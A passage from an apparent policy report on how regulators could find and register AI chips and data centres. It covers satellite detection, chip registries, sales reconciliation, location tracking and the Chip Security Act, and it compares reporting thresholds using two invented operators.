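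Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster. European operators already have to declare sites of about this size, since the EU's reporting minimum is 0.5 MW.

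Four sites are very few, and a classifier that could find half of all small data centres would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might start to fail anywhere in that range (roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents).

The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten report it as a percentage without the number of sites. If the classifier found ten sites out of ten, its true success rate could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If it found a hundred out of a hundred, that lower bound would rise to 97%. The classifier is good evidence that a regulator can find many large sites cheaply, but not a reason to set a legal minimum at exactly 10 MW.

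### Following chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart would focus on the chips. A site with 5,000 H100s uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal the site. A duty to declare every data centre above a threshold such as 5 MW could also cover sites that run classified government networks. Governments would be reluctant to admit inspectors to those sites, and the inspectors would only want to know about AI chips anyway.

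New AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, so a regulator can start counting chips at a few known places. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data-centre construction. They think focusing on data centres may be enough for a domestic law, where operators are less determined to cheat, or for an agreement that covers only sites above 50,000 chips.

Tracking chips after they leave the factory depends on good records. Under the registry that Scher and Thiergart describe, owners tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and update the entry when they sell them. Inspectors then visit the declared sites and look for a random sample of the listed chips. If one resale goes unrecorded, the registry shows the wrong owner, and the regulator may never learn about later sales of the same chip.

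### Knowing the owner but not the address

Researchers have attributed 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data, about 78%, to an owning company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from sales estimates, divides the chips among owners using company disclosures and analysts' figures, and reports the median result of a statistical model. It can estimate how many chips Microsoft owns, but an inspector can't use it to identify those chips because nobody tracked them individually.

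It doesn't give the chips' locations either. A company with its headquarters in one country may keep its chips in another, and chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as Microsoft's. The figures mostly record a sale when the chipmaker delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The chips may not start running in a data centre until weeks or months later.

No newer count of attributed chips seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Epoch AI reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle now control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. A regulator could therefore learn about most of it by writing to these five companies. Small owners are in the remaining third. Epoch AI groups many of them under "Other" and has no full breakdown.

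The 20.2 million figure also omits some of the world's chips. Epoch AI explains that the data begin in 2022 and leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. A university's V100s from 2019 wouldn't appear, for example. The estimates for China also exclude smuggled chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they use as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is helpful for a treaty aimed at giant clusters, but a million H100s could also be spread across 62,500 sites of 16 chips each.

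### Reconciling purchases with declarations

A regulator can get much further with actual sales records, by comparing what each operator should have with what it declares:

expected stock = stock at the last count + purchases − sales − certified scrap

Suppose the company with a thousand sites had 10,500 H100s at the last count. It has since bought 2,000, sold 400 and had 100 destroyed, so it should have 12,000. If it declares 11,000, it has to explain where the other thousand are. The regulator can find this gap without knowing about any of the company's cupboards, because an order for 2,000 chips is easier to notice than twelve chips in a cupboard. If the records include serial numbers, the regulator also gets a list of the missing chips and their last known buyer.

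Reconciliation is less precise for a whole country. The invented country from the coverage curve has a million H100-equivalents. If its sales records could be wrong by 2% in either direction, the expected total is anywhere from 980,000 to 1,020,000, and a shortfall of 12,000 could easily come from errors in the records.

Installation delays cause a similar problem. If the country imports 30,000 chips a month and operators take two months to install them, at any time 60,000 chips will have been sold but not yet installed at a declared site. Dealers and server assemblers should therefore report their stock too.

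If a thousand unrelated owners had 12 chips each, the regulator would have to compare a thousand small purchases with a thousand declarations. A computer can do this quickly, as long as sellers recorded the buyer in each sale.

### Chips sold before tracking began

The formula needs a first count, which doesn't exist for chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that there were millions of these AI chips and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. A regulator would have to build the first count from declarations, old invoices and inspections. If it missed 500 of a company's chips, no later calculation would show that they were missing.

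Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking captured every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when an agreement began. That search would still be hard, but they would not have to repeat it every year.

Chips that report their own location could help inspectors find undeclared sites. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes software that estimates where a chip is from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. A signal travels about 200 km through fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Using several servers would narrow this down, perhaps to a country, but could not distinguish between two buildings in the same city, so compiling a register of sites would still require visits in person.

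Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on its Blackwell chips, such as the B200, and was only exploring support for older chips such as the H100 and A100. The chips that had no initial count would therefore get it last. By 30 November 2026, Nvidia's tracking tool covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million.

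### The Chip Security Act

On 4 December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips through the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had just agreed to include it in the final annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

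Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a location signal from the chip or periodic audits at the buyer's site. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also allowed some American companies to certify that all their chips were accounted for.

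Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. The objection is fair, because an inspector who visits on a known date learns little about the rest of the year.

The Act would only partly substitute for a register. As worded in March, it would not cover chips that stay in the United States, and it would apparently cover chips already abroad only when they changed hands or crossed a border. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Act would not require anyone to list the sites in a country or their total capacity.

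The industry has disputed whether tracking is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. At the end of November Nvidia announced that it would make some foreign cloud providers use its tracking tool for government audits, and would check customers' sites after delivery. It is now hard to argue that tracking new chips is impossible, although nobody has shown that it works for small owners.

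### What each method can establish about a small site

| Method | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sales reconciliation | A known buyer has not declared all its chips | Gives a name, not necessarily an address; fails after unrecorded resales |
| Utility records | A building uses unusually high and steady power | Cannot identify AI chips; very small sites do not stand out |
| Inspection | The exact number and models of chips in a building | Needs an address and a right of entry |
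| Whistleblowing | Where chips are and who runs them | Somebody has to know and be willing to report |

Utility records are least useful for finding small sites, where a regulator most needs help. Koopmanschap and Barten note that even a steady 10 MW load could belong to a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified. Each of the thousand sites in the running example uses only about as much power as a dozen American homes.

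False alarms would add to the work. Suppose a utility has a million ordinary business customers and another thousand with undeclared AI sites. A test that flagged all thousand, but also 1% of the ordinary customers, would produce 11,000 names, and only one in eleven would have an undeclared site. Ansari found no published study that measures the false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use, so the real proportion could be higher or much lower.

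Inspectors can determine what is in a building, but random visits are a poor way to find small undeclared sites. If a thousand such sites were scattered among a million buildings, a hundred random visits would have about a 10% chance of finding one. Random checks work much better on chips that an operator has declared. If 100 of a site's 1,000 listed chips are missing, checking 30 at random has a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip, which tells the inspector that there are chips somewhere else.

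Whistleblower programmes are relatively simple to start. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are unsure how effective they would be, because that depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. If each person who knew about a violation had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a site with three such people would have a 6% chance of exposure that year, and a project with a hundred would have an 87% chance. Baker and colleagues are also considering projects that use thousands of chips for months, so a single rack in a university department is well outside their scope.

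The company with a thousand sites would need many technicians, which makes exposure more likely. But a technician who installs 12 chips may not know about the other 11,988, or that the company should have declared them. A reporting channel should therefore accept tips that give only an address and a chip model, which the regulator can compare with the company's declaration.

The methods also differ in how much help they need from the country under suspicion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, groups ten methods partly on this basis. A national regulator can order a utility to hand over its records, but a treaty body has to ask the government, which may itself be the violator. For small sites, a national regulator should start with sales reconciliation, because it identifies the buyer, and then use the other methods to locate the site.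 A treaty body can do the same only if it gets sales data from the countries where the chips are made, as well as from the buyer's government.

### Does this require control over all computing?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects that governing AI through hardware amounts to governing computing in general, which would require an unrealistic degree of control. The detection limits give this objection some support, because a regulator that relied on searching for 17 chips would have to look inside a vast number of ordinary buildings.

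The usual reply is that advanced AI chips have a very concentrated supply chain, whose main bottlenecks are described by Koopmanschap and Barten. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Governments that could get records from these firms and their customers would know about nearly every new AI chip without supervising personal computers. In principle this works for small owners too, because the record begins at the factory, whatever the size of the site where the chip ends up.

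Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may not stay this concentrated for long. Hardware that measures its own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Factory and sales records need no new technology, so governments could start keeping them much sooner.

The reply is weaker for hardware already in circulation or bought for other purposes. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude gaming cards and ordinary processors from their analysis, and Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring consumer hardware could cause major privacy problems. Mueller's objection is therefore strongest against a rule that tries to find every large collection of gaming cards. A register limited to data-centre AI chips largely avoids the objection, but it will miss an internet café with 50 gaming cards.

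## Applying the rules to two operators

Two invented operators show how much the rules' results differ even when nobody hides anything. Both are American companies that use only H100s, each assumed to draw 1 kW, including its share of the cooling.

| Operator | Site | H100s | Power | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | First building | 60,000 | 60 MW | 800 Gbit/s to the second building |
| One | Second building, 300 m away | 50,000 | 50 MW | 800 Gbit/s to the first building |
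| One | Remote site, 40 km away | 9,000 | 9 MW | 400 Gbit/s to the first building |
| One | Rented cage | 200 | 200 kW | 10 Gbit/s |
| One | 40 small sites of 12 | 480 | 12 kW each | 10 Gbit/s |
| Two | 2,000 inference sites of 12 | 24,000 | 12 kW each | 10 Gbit/s |

A cage is a fenced-off area in a shared data-centre hall. Operator One has 119,680 chips, almost all at three sites. Operator Two has a fifth as many and no large site. Each of its sites answers customers' queries with its own copy of a finished model.

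### Eight tests, two operators

The results below assume that every test is in force where the sites are, including the tests in the order that Trump revoked and in the bills that Congress has not passed.

| Test | Operator One | Operator Two |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | **Unclear:** reports 110,000 chips if the two buildings are a "single datacenter", otherwise nothing | Nothing to report |
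| Commerce proposal, 2024 | Reports; **unclear** whether the cluster has 110,000 or 119,000 chips | Nothing to report |
| MIRI draft, as amended | Registers 119,200; **unclear** for the 480 at small sites | **Unclear:** registers all 24,000 or none |
| EU, 500 kW | Reports the two buildings and the remote site | Nothing to report |
| BAAJA cost rule, 20 MW | Covered | **Unclear:** 24 MW in total, but some sites may not count |
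| GRID Act, 20 MW | Covers each of the two buildings | Not covered |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act, 50 MW | Reports; **unclear** which sites besides the first building | Nothing to report |
| Markey discussion draft, 50 MW | Covered | Not covered |

Operator One must declare something under nearly every test that requires a declaration, so the wording mostly affects how much a company of this kind declares. With Operator Two, the regulator could learn of 24,000 chips or none, depending on the wording.

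### One data centre or two

Executive Order 14110 is the exception for Operator One. Its two buildings can do 1.09 × 10^20 operations per second together, but 5.9 × 10^19 and 5.0 × 10^19 separately, and the order did not define when two buildings count as one data centre. Ordinary usage favours counting them together. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* describes the largest facilities as occupying whole buildings or groups of buildings. It also quotes a 2007 energy law that defines a data centre as "any facility that primarily contains electronic equipment", but that definition leaves open whether two buildings are one facility. A cautious company would have reported, though a company that preferred not to would have had a defensible reason.

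The Commerce proposal avoids this question because it groups sites by their network links. The 800 Gbit/s link joins the two buildings into one cluster, which exceeds the threshold without the remote site. If the 400 Gbit/s line also counts as "data center networking", the cluster grows to 119,000 chips, or 1.18 × 10^20 operations per second. Operator One could still argue that it had nothing to report if its 800 Gbit/s link consisted of eight 100 Gbit/s cables, because the proposal does not say whether to add the cables' speeds together.

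If Operator One planned to switch on the link between its buildings in September, the proposal would presumably also have required it to say so in the notice due on 15 April under the Federal Register text, because joining two smaller clusters is one way of "developing" a large one.

Under the EU test, counting the buildings together rather than separately changes only the number of returns. The rented cage is below 500 kW, but if the landlord's data centre is above that threshold, the cage's electricity would appear in the figures for the whole building.

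### Inference sites and "workloads together"

Under the MIRI draft, each of Operator Two's sites is below both limits, with 12 H100-equivalents and 960 GB of memory. The sites become reportable only if they form a networked cluster. A single 10 Gbit/s link falls short of the 25 Gbit/s test, but any three total 30 Gbit/s if the treaty body sums bandwidth across the whole network.

The remaining condition is that the sites are "networked to perform workloads together", and whether they meet it depends on what counts as a workload. A single site handles each customer's query from start to finish, so the sites don't meet the condition if a workload is one query. They do if a workload is the whole service, because the company's software sends each query to whichever site is free. The first reading fits the clause's purpose better, because MIRI explains the clause as a way of covering distributed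 training.

Small changes in how Operator Two works would decide the question against it. At 16 bits per parameter, a site's 960 GB can hold a model with at most 480 billion parameters. To run a model with a trillion, the company would have to split it over at least three sites, which would then work together on every answer. Using idle sites at night to generate attempts for reinforcement learning would probably also count as joint work. An inspector could not see either change from outside.

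The answer matters a great deal to Operator Two. Scher and colleagues would let the company keep running existing models, but only in monitored facilities, and inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to the chips. Nobody could provide that access at 2,000 sites, so the company would probably have to move its hardware into a few large buildings.

Whether inference sites count as a networked cluster also matters to the other parties. At 40% utilisation, 24,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 hours if they worked together perfectly, or in about a week if they needed six times as much computation. Negotiators should therefore settle the question in the treaty. One sensible option is to exclude inference sites from the definition of a networked cluster but still require any operator with a large total to declare them.

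### Two 20 MW lines with opposite results

BAAJA's cost rule combines sites under common ownership, so Operator Two's 24 MW appears to make it a covered load. But the rule excludes computing equipment that is ancillary to a facility with another main purpose. If the company keeps its chips in purpose-built roadside cabinets, all 24 MW should count. If 334 or more of the 2,000 sites are in the back rooms of shops and clinics, the remaining sites come to less than 20 MW and the company is outside the rule.

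This assumes that Congress kept the September 2026 wording. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* reports that the version the Senate passed still had the 20 MW threshold, but the article does not mention the common-ownership wording, on which Operator Two's result depends.

Even if Operator Two is covered, the cost rule may barely affect it, because a utility seldom needs a new substation to supply another 12 kW. Another part of the September text could affect it more, because it lets states treat covered loads as a separate customer class with less favourable rates than other industries. Legal 500 points out that this part does not expressly exempt loads that were already connected.

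Senator Hawley's bill, the *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (GRID Act; US Senate, 2026), applies its 20 MW threshold to each data centre, so of the sites in the table it covers only Operator One's two buildings. Its consequences are far heavier than those of a register, because Operator One would have to stop taking power from the grid. It could delay this for existing data centres by up to ten years by obtaining a certificate, renewed annually, that they do not raise other customers' rates. The penalty for a violation is at least $1 million a day. A company would therefore have good reason to build several 19 MW halls instead of one large one.

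Operator Two is below both 50 MW thresholds even if all its sites are counted together. Operator One's second building is at exactly 50 MW, and both texts require more than 50 MW. It therefore counts only in combination with the first building, either because the two are "adjacent" under the AI Environmental Impacts Act or because they have the same owner in the same utility area under the discussion draft from the Office of Senator Markey.

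That draft would also let the Federal Communications Commission add criteria, including "anticircumvention provisions", to part of the definition of a data centre. These would not help with a company like Operator Two. A data centre has to meet all the criteria in the definition, so adding a criterion could only narrow it.

### An illustrative combined rule

The following rule uses devices from the emissions, chemical and nuclear systems. Its numbers are illustrations, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

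1. An operator declares every site with 100 or more H100-equivalents.
2. If all its sites together exceed 10,000 H100-equivalents, it declares the smaller sites too.
3. It may leave out the smaller sites only if their combined total is below 500 and also below 2% of everything it has.

Operator One declares its two buildings, the remote site and the cage under the first step, for a total of 119,200 chips. This is far above 10,000, so it also has to consider its small sites. They hold 480 chips, or 0.4% of its total. Two per cent would be 2,394, so the lower limit of 500 applies, and the company may leave out all 40 small sites.

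Operator Two has no site with 100 or more chips, so a rule that stopped at the first step would miss it. The second step covers it because its total is 24,000 chips. Its small sites would be exempt only if they held fewer than 480 chips together, but they hold all 24,000, so the company must declare everything.

The rule does not refer to links, workloads, buildings or megawatts, so it avoids the unclear results in the earlier table. Operator Two can work out its duty by multiplying 2,000 by 12. The drawback is that the rule treats a network of inference sites the same as a training cluster of equal size. That is acceptable for a register, but a treaty would still need a separate test for sites that train together.

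### A hundred small omissions

If 100 unrelated operators each leave out 480 chips, the register omits 48,000 chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, and at that price the missing chips are worth about $1.5 billion.

Under the percentage limit, an operator can leave out 480 chips only if it has more than 24,000. The hundred operators must therefore have over 2.4 million chips between them, and the chips they leave out are less than 2% of that total. A gap of that size would be acceptable in an industrial survey but not in a treaty inspection.

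A national cap of 20,000 limits the gap directly if each operator reports how many chips it has left out. With 41 operators, the total is 19,680. A forty-second would bring it to 20,160, so the regulator must refuse that claim and every later one of the same size.

This is unfair to the other 59 operators, so the regulator should lower everyone's allowance in the next reporting period and set a date for operators to declare the difference. Shared equally, 20,000 comes to 200 each.

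The combined rule works badly here because its exemption is all or nothing. An operator with 480 chips at small sites and an allowance of 200 would have to declare all 40 of those sites. The national total of omitted chips would fall from 48,000 to zero, but the regulator would receive 4,000 extra entries. If operators had to declare only the excess, each could leave out 16 sites with 192 chips and declare the other 24. This would limit the national total of omitted chips to 19,200 and add 2,400 entries. A drafter who wants a national cap should therefore adopt the excess-only version from the start.

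Equal shares also waste part of the cap when some operators need less than their share. Suppose 50 operators want to omit 480 chips each and the other 50 want to omit 60 each. The second group uses 3,000 of the 20,000, which leaves 17,000, or 340 for each operator in the first group. The regulator can find this figure by raising the common allowance until the claims add up to the cap.

A survey can let existing omissions stand until the new date, but under a treaty the country would have to bring its exempt total below the cap before anyone installed more chips. A treaty that prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP would also need a cap far lower than 20,000.

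The cap also misses some operators. A company with 833 sites of 12 chips each has 9,996 chips, just under the 10,000 at which the second step applies, so it declares nothing and reports no exempt total. Three such companies would together have more chips than the national cap allows. This gap is larger than the one the cap was meant to close, and the remedy is to lower the 10,000 threshold.

### Changing one number at a time

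Each row below changes one feature of the combined rule or of the operators and leaves the rest unchanged. None of these cases has a national cap.

| Change | Operator One declares | Operator Two declares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 119,200 | 24,000 |
| Site minimum of 10 instead of 100 | **119,680** | 24,000 |
| Site minimum of 250 | **119,680** | 24,000 |
| Operator total of 1,000 instead of 10,000 | 119,200 | 24,000 |
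| Operator total of 30,000 | 119,200 | **0** |
| Percentage limit of 1% instead of 2% | 119,200 | 24,000 |
| Percentage limit of 0.4% | **119,680** | 24,000 |
| Fixed limit of 400 instead of 500 | **119,680** | 24,000 |
| Fixed limit of 1,000 | 119,200 | 24,000 |
| Only the excess over the limits is declared | 119,200 | **23,532** |
| 42 small sites at Operator One instead of 40 | **119,704** | 24,000 |
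| 800 sites at Operator Two instead of 2,000 | 119,200 | **0** |

The operator total is by far the most important choice. Raising it to 30,000 removes 24,000 chips from the register, while the other changes to the rule affect fewer than 500. Lowering it to 1,000 makes no difference to these two companies, but an operator that spreads its chips over sites of 12 could then hold at most 996 without declaring any, down from 9,996.

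The limits on the exemption hardly matter to Operator Two, whose small sites hold about 50 times the permitted amount. They affect Operator One only if it expands. It is 20 chips below the fixed limit, so it can add one small site, but adding two would oblige it to declare all 42. Under the excess-only version, it would declare one site and continue to omit the other 41, which is another argument for that version. The percentage limit has no effect on an operator with more than 25,000 chips unless the drafter sets it very low.

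Raising the site minimum to 250 increases Operator One's paperwork instead of reducing it. The cage becomes a small site, which brings the total at small sites to 680 chips. That exceeds the fixed limit, so the exemption no longer applies and Operator One has to list 40 sites that it could leave out before. A drafter who raises the site minimum should check whether the fixed limit has to rise too.

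The existing and proposed tests depend on other numbers, such as link speed. If Operator One slowed the link between its two buildings to 300 Gbit/s, the Commerce proposal would count one cluster of 69,000 chips and another of 50,000, and the company would have nothing to report. But if the remote site had a 400 Gbit/s line to each building, the chain through that site would still join all 119,000 chips, and slowing the direct link would make no difference. The combined rule gives the same answer in both cases.

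Whether BAAJA covers Operator Two depends on how much power each chip uses. Its sites reach a total of 20 MW only if each chip uses at least 0.83 kW. At 0.7 kW, roughly the average for the world's current stock of AI hardware, the total is 16.8 MW and the company falls outside the rule, even though its computing speed is the same.

Under the MIRI draft, the chip model matters most. If Operator Two replaced its H100s with H200s, each site would exceed the memory limit and need its own registration, however "workloads together" is interpreted. MIRI estimates from simulations that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on scattered hardware and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. This effect depends on which chips a violator can get, because the memory limit makes no difference for H100s.
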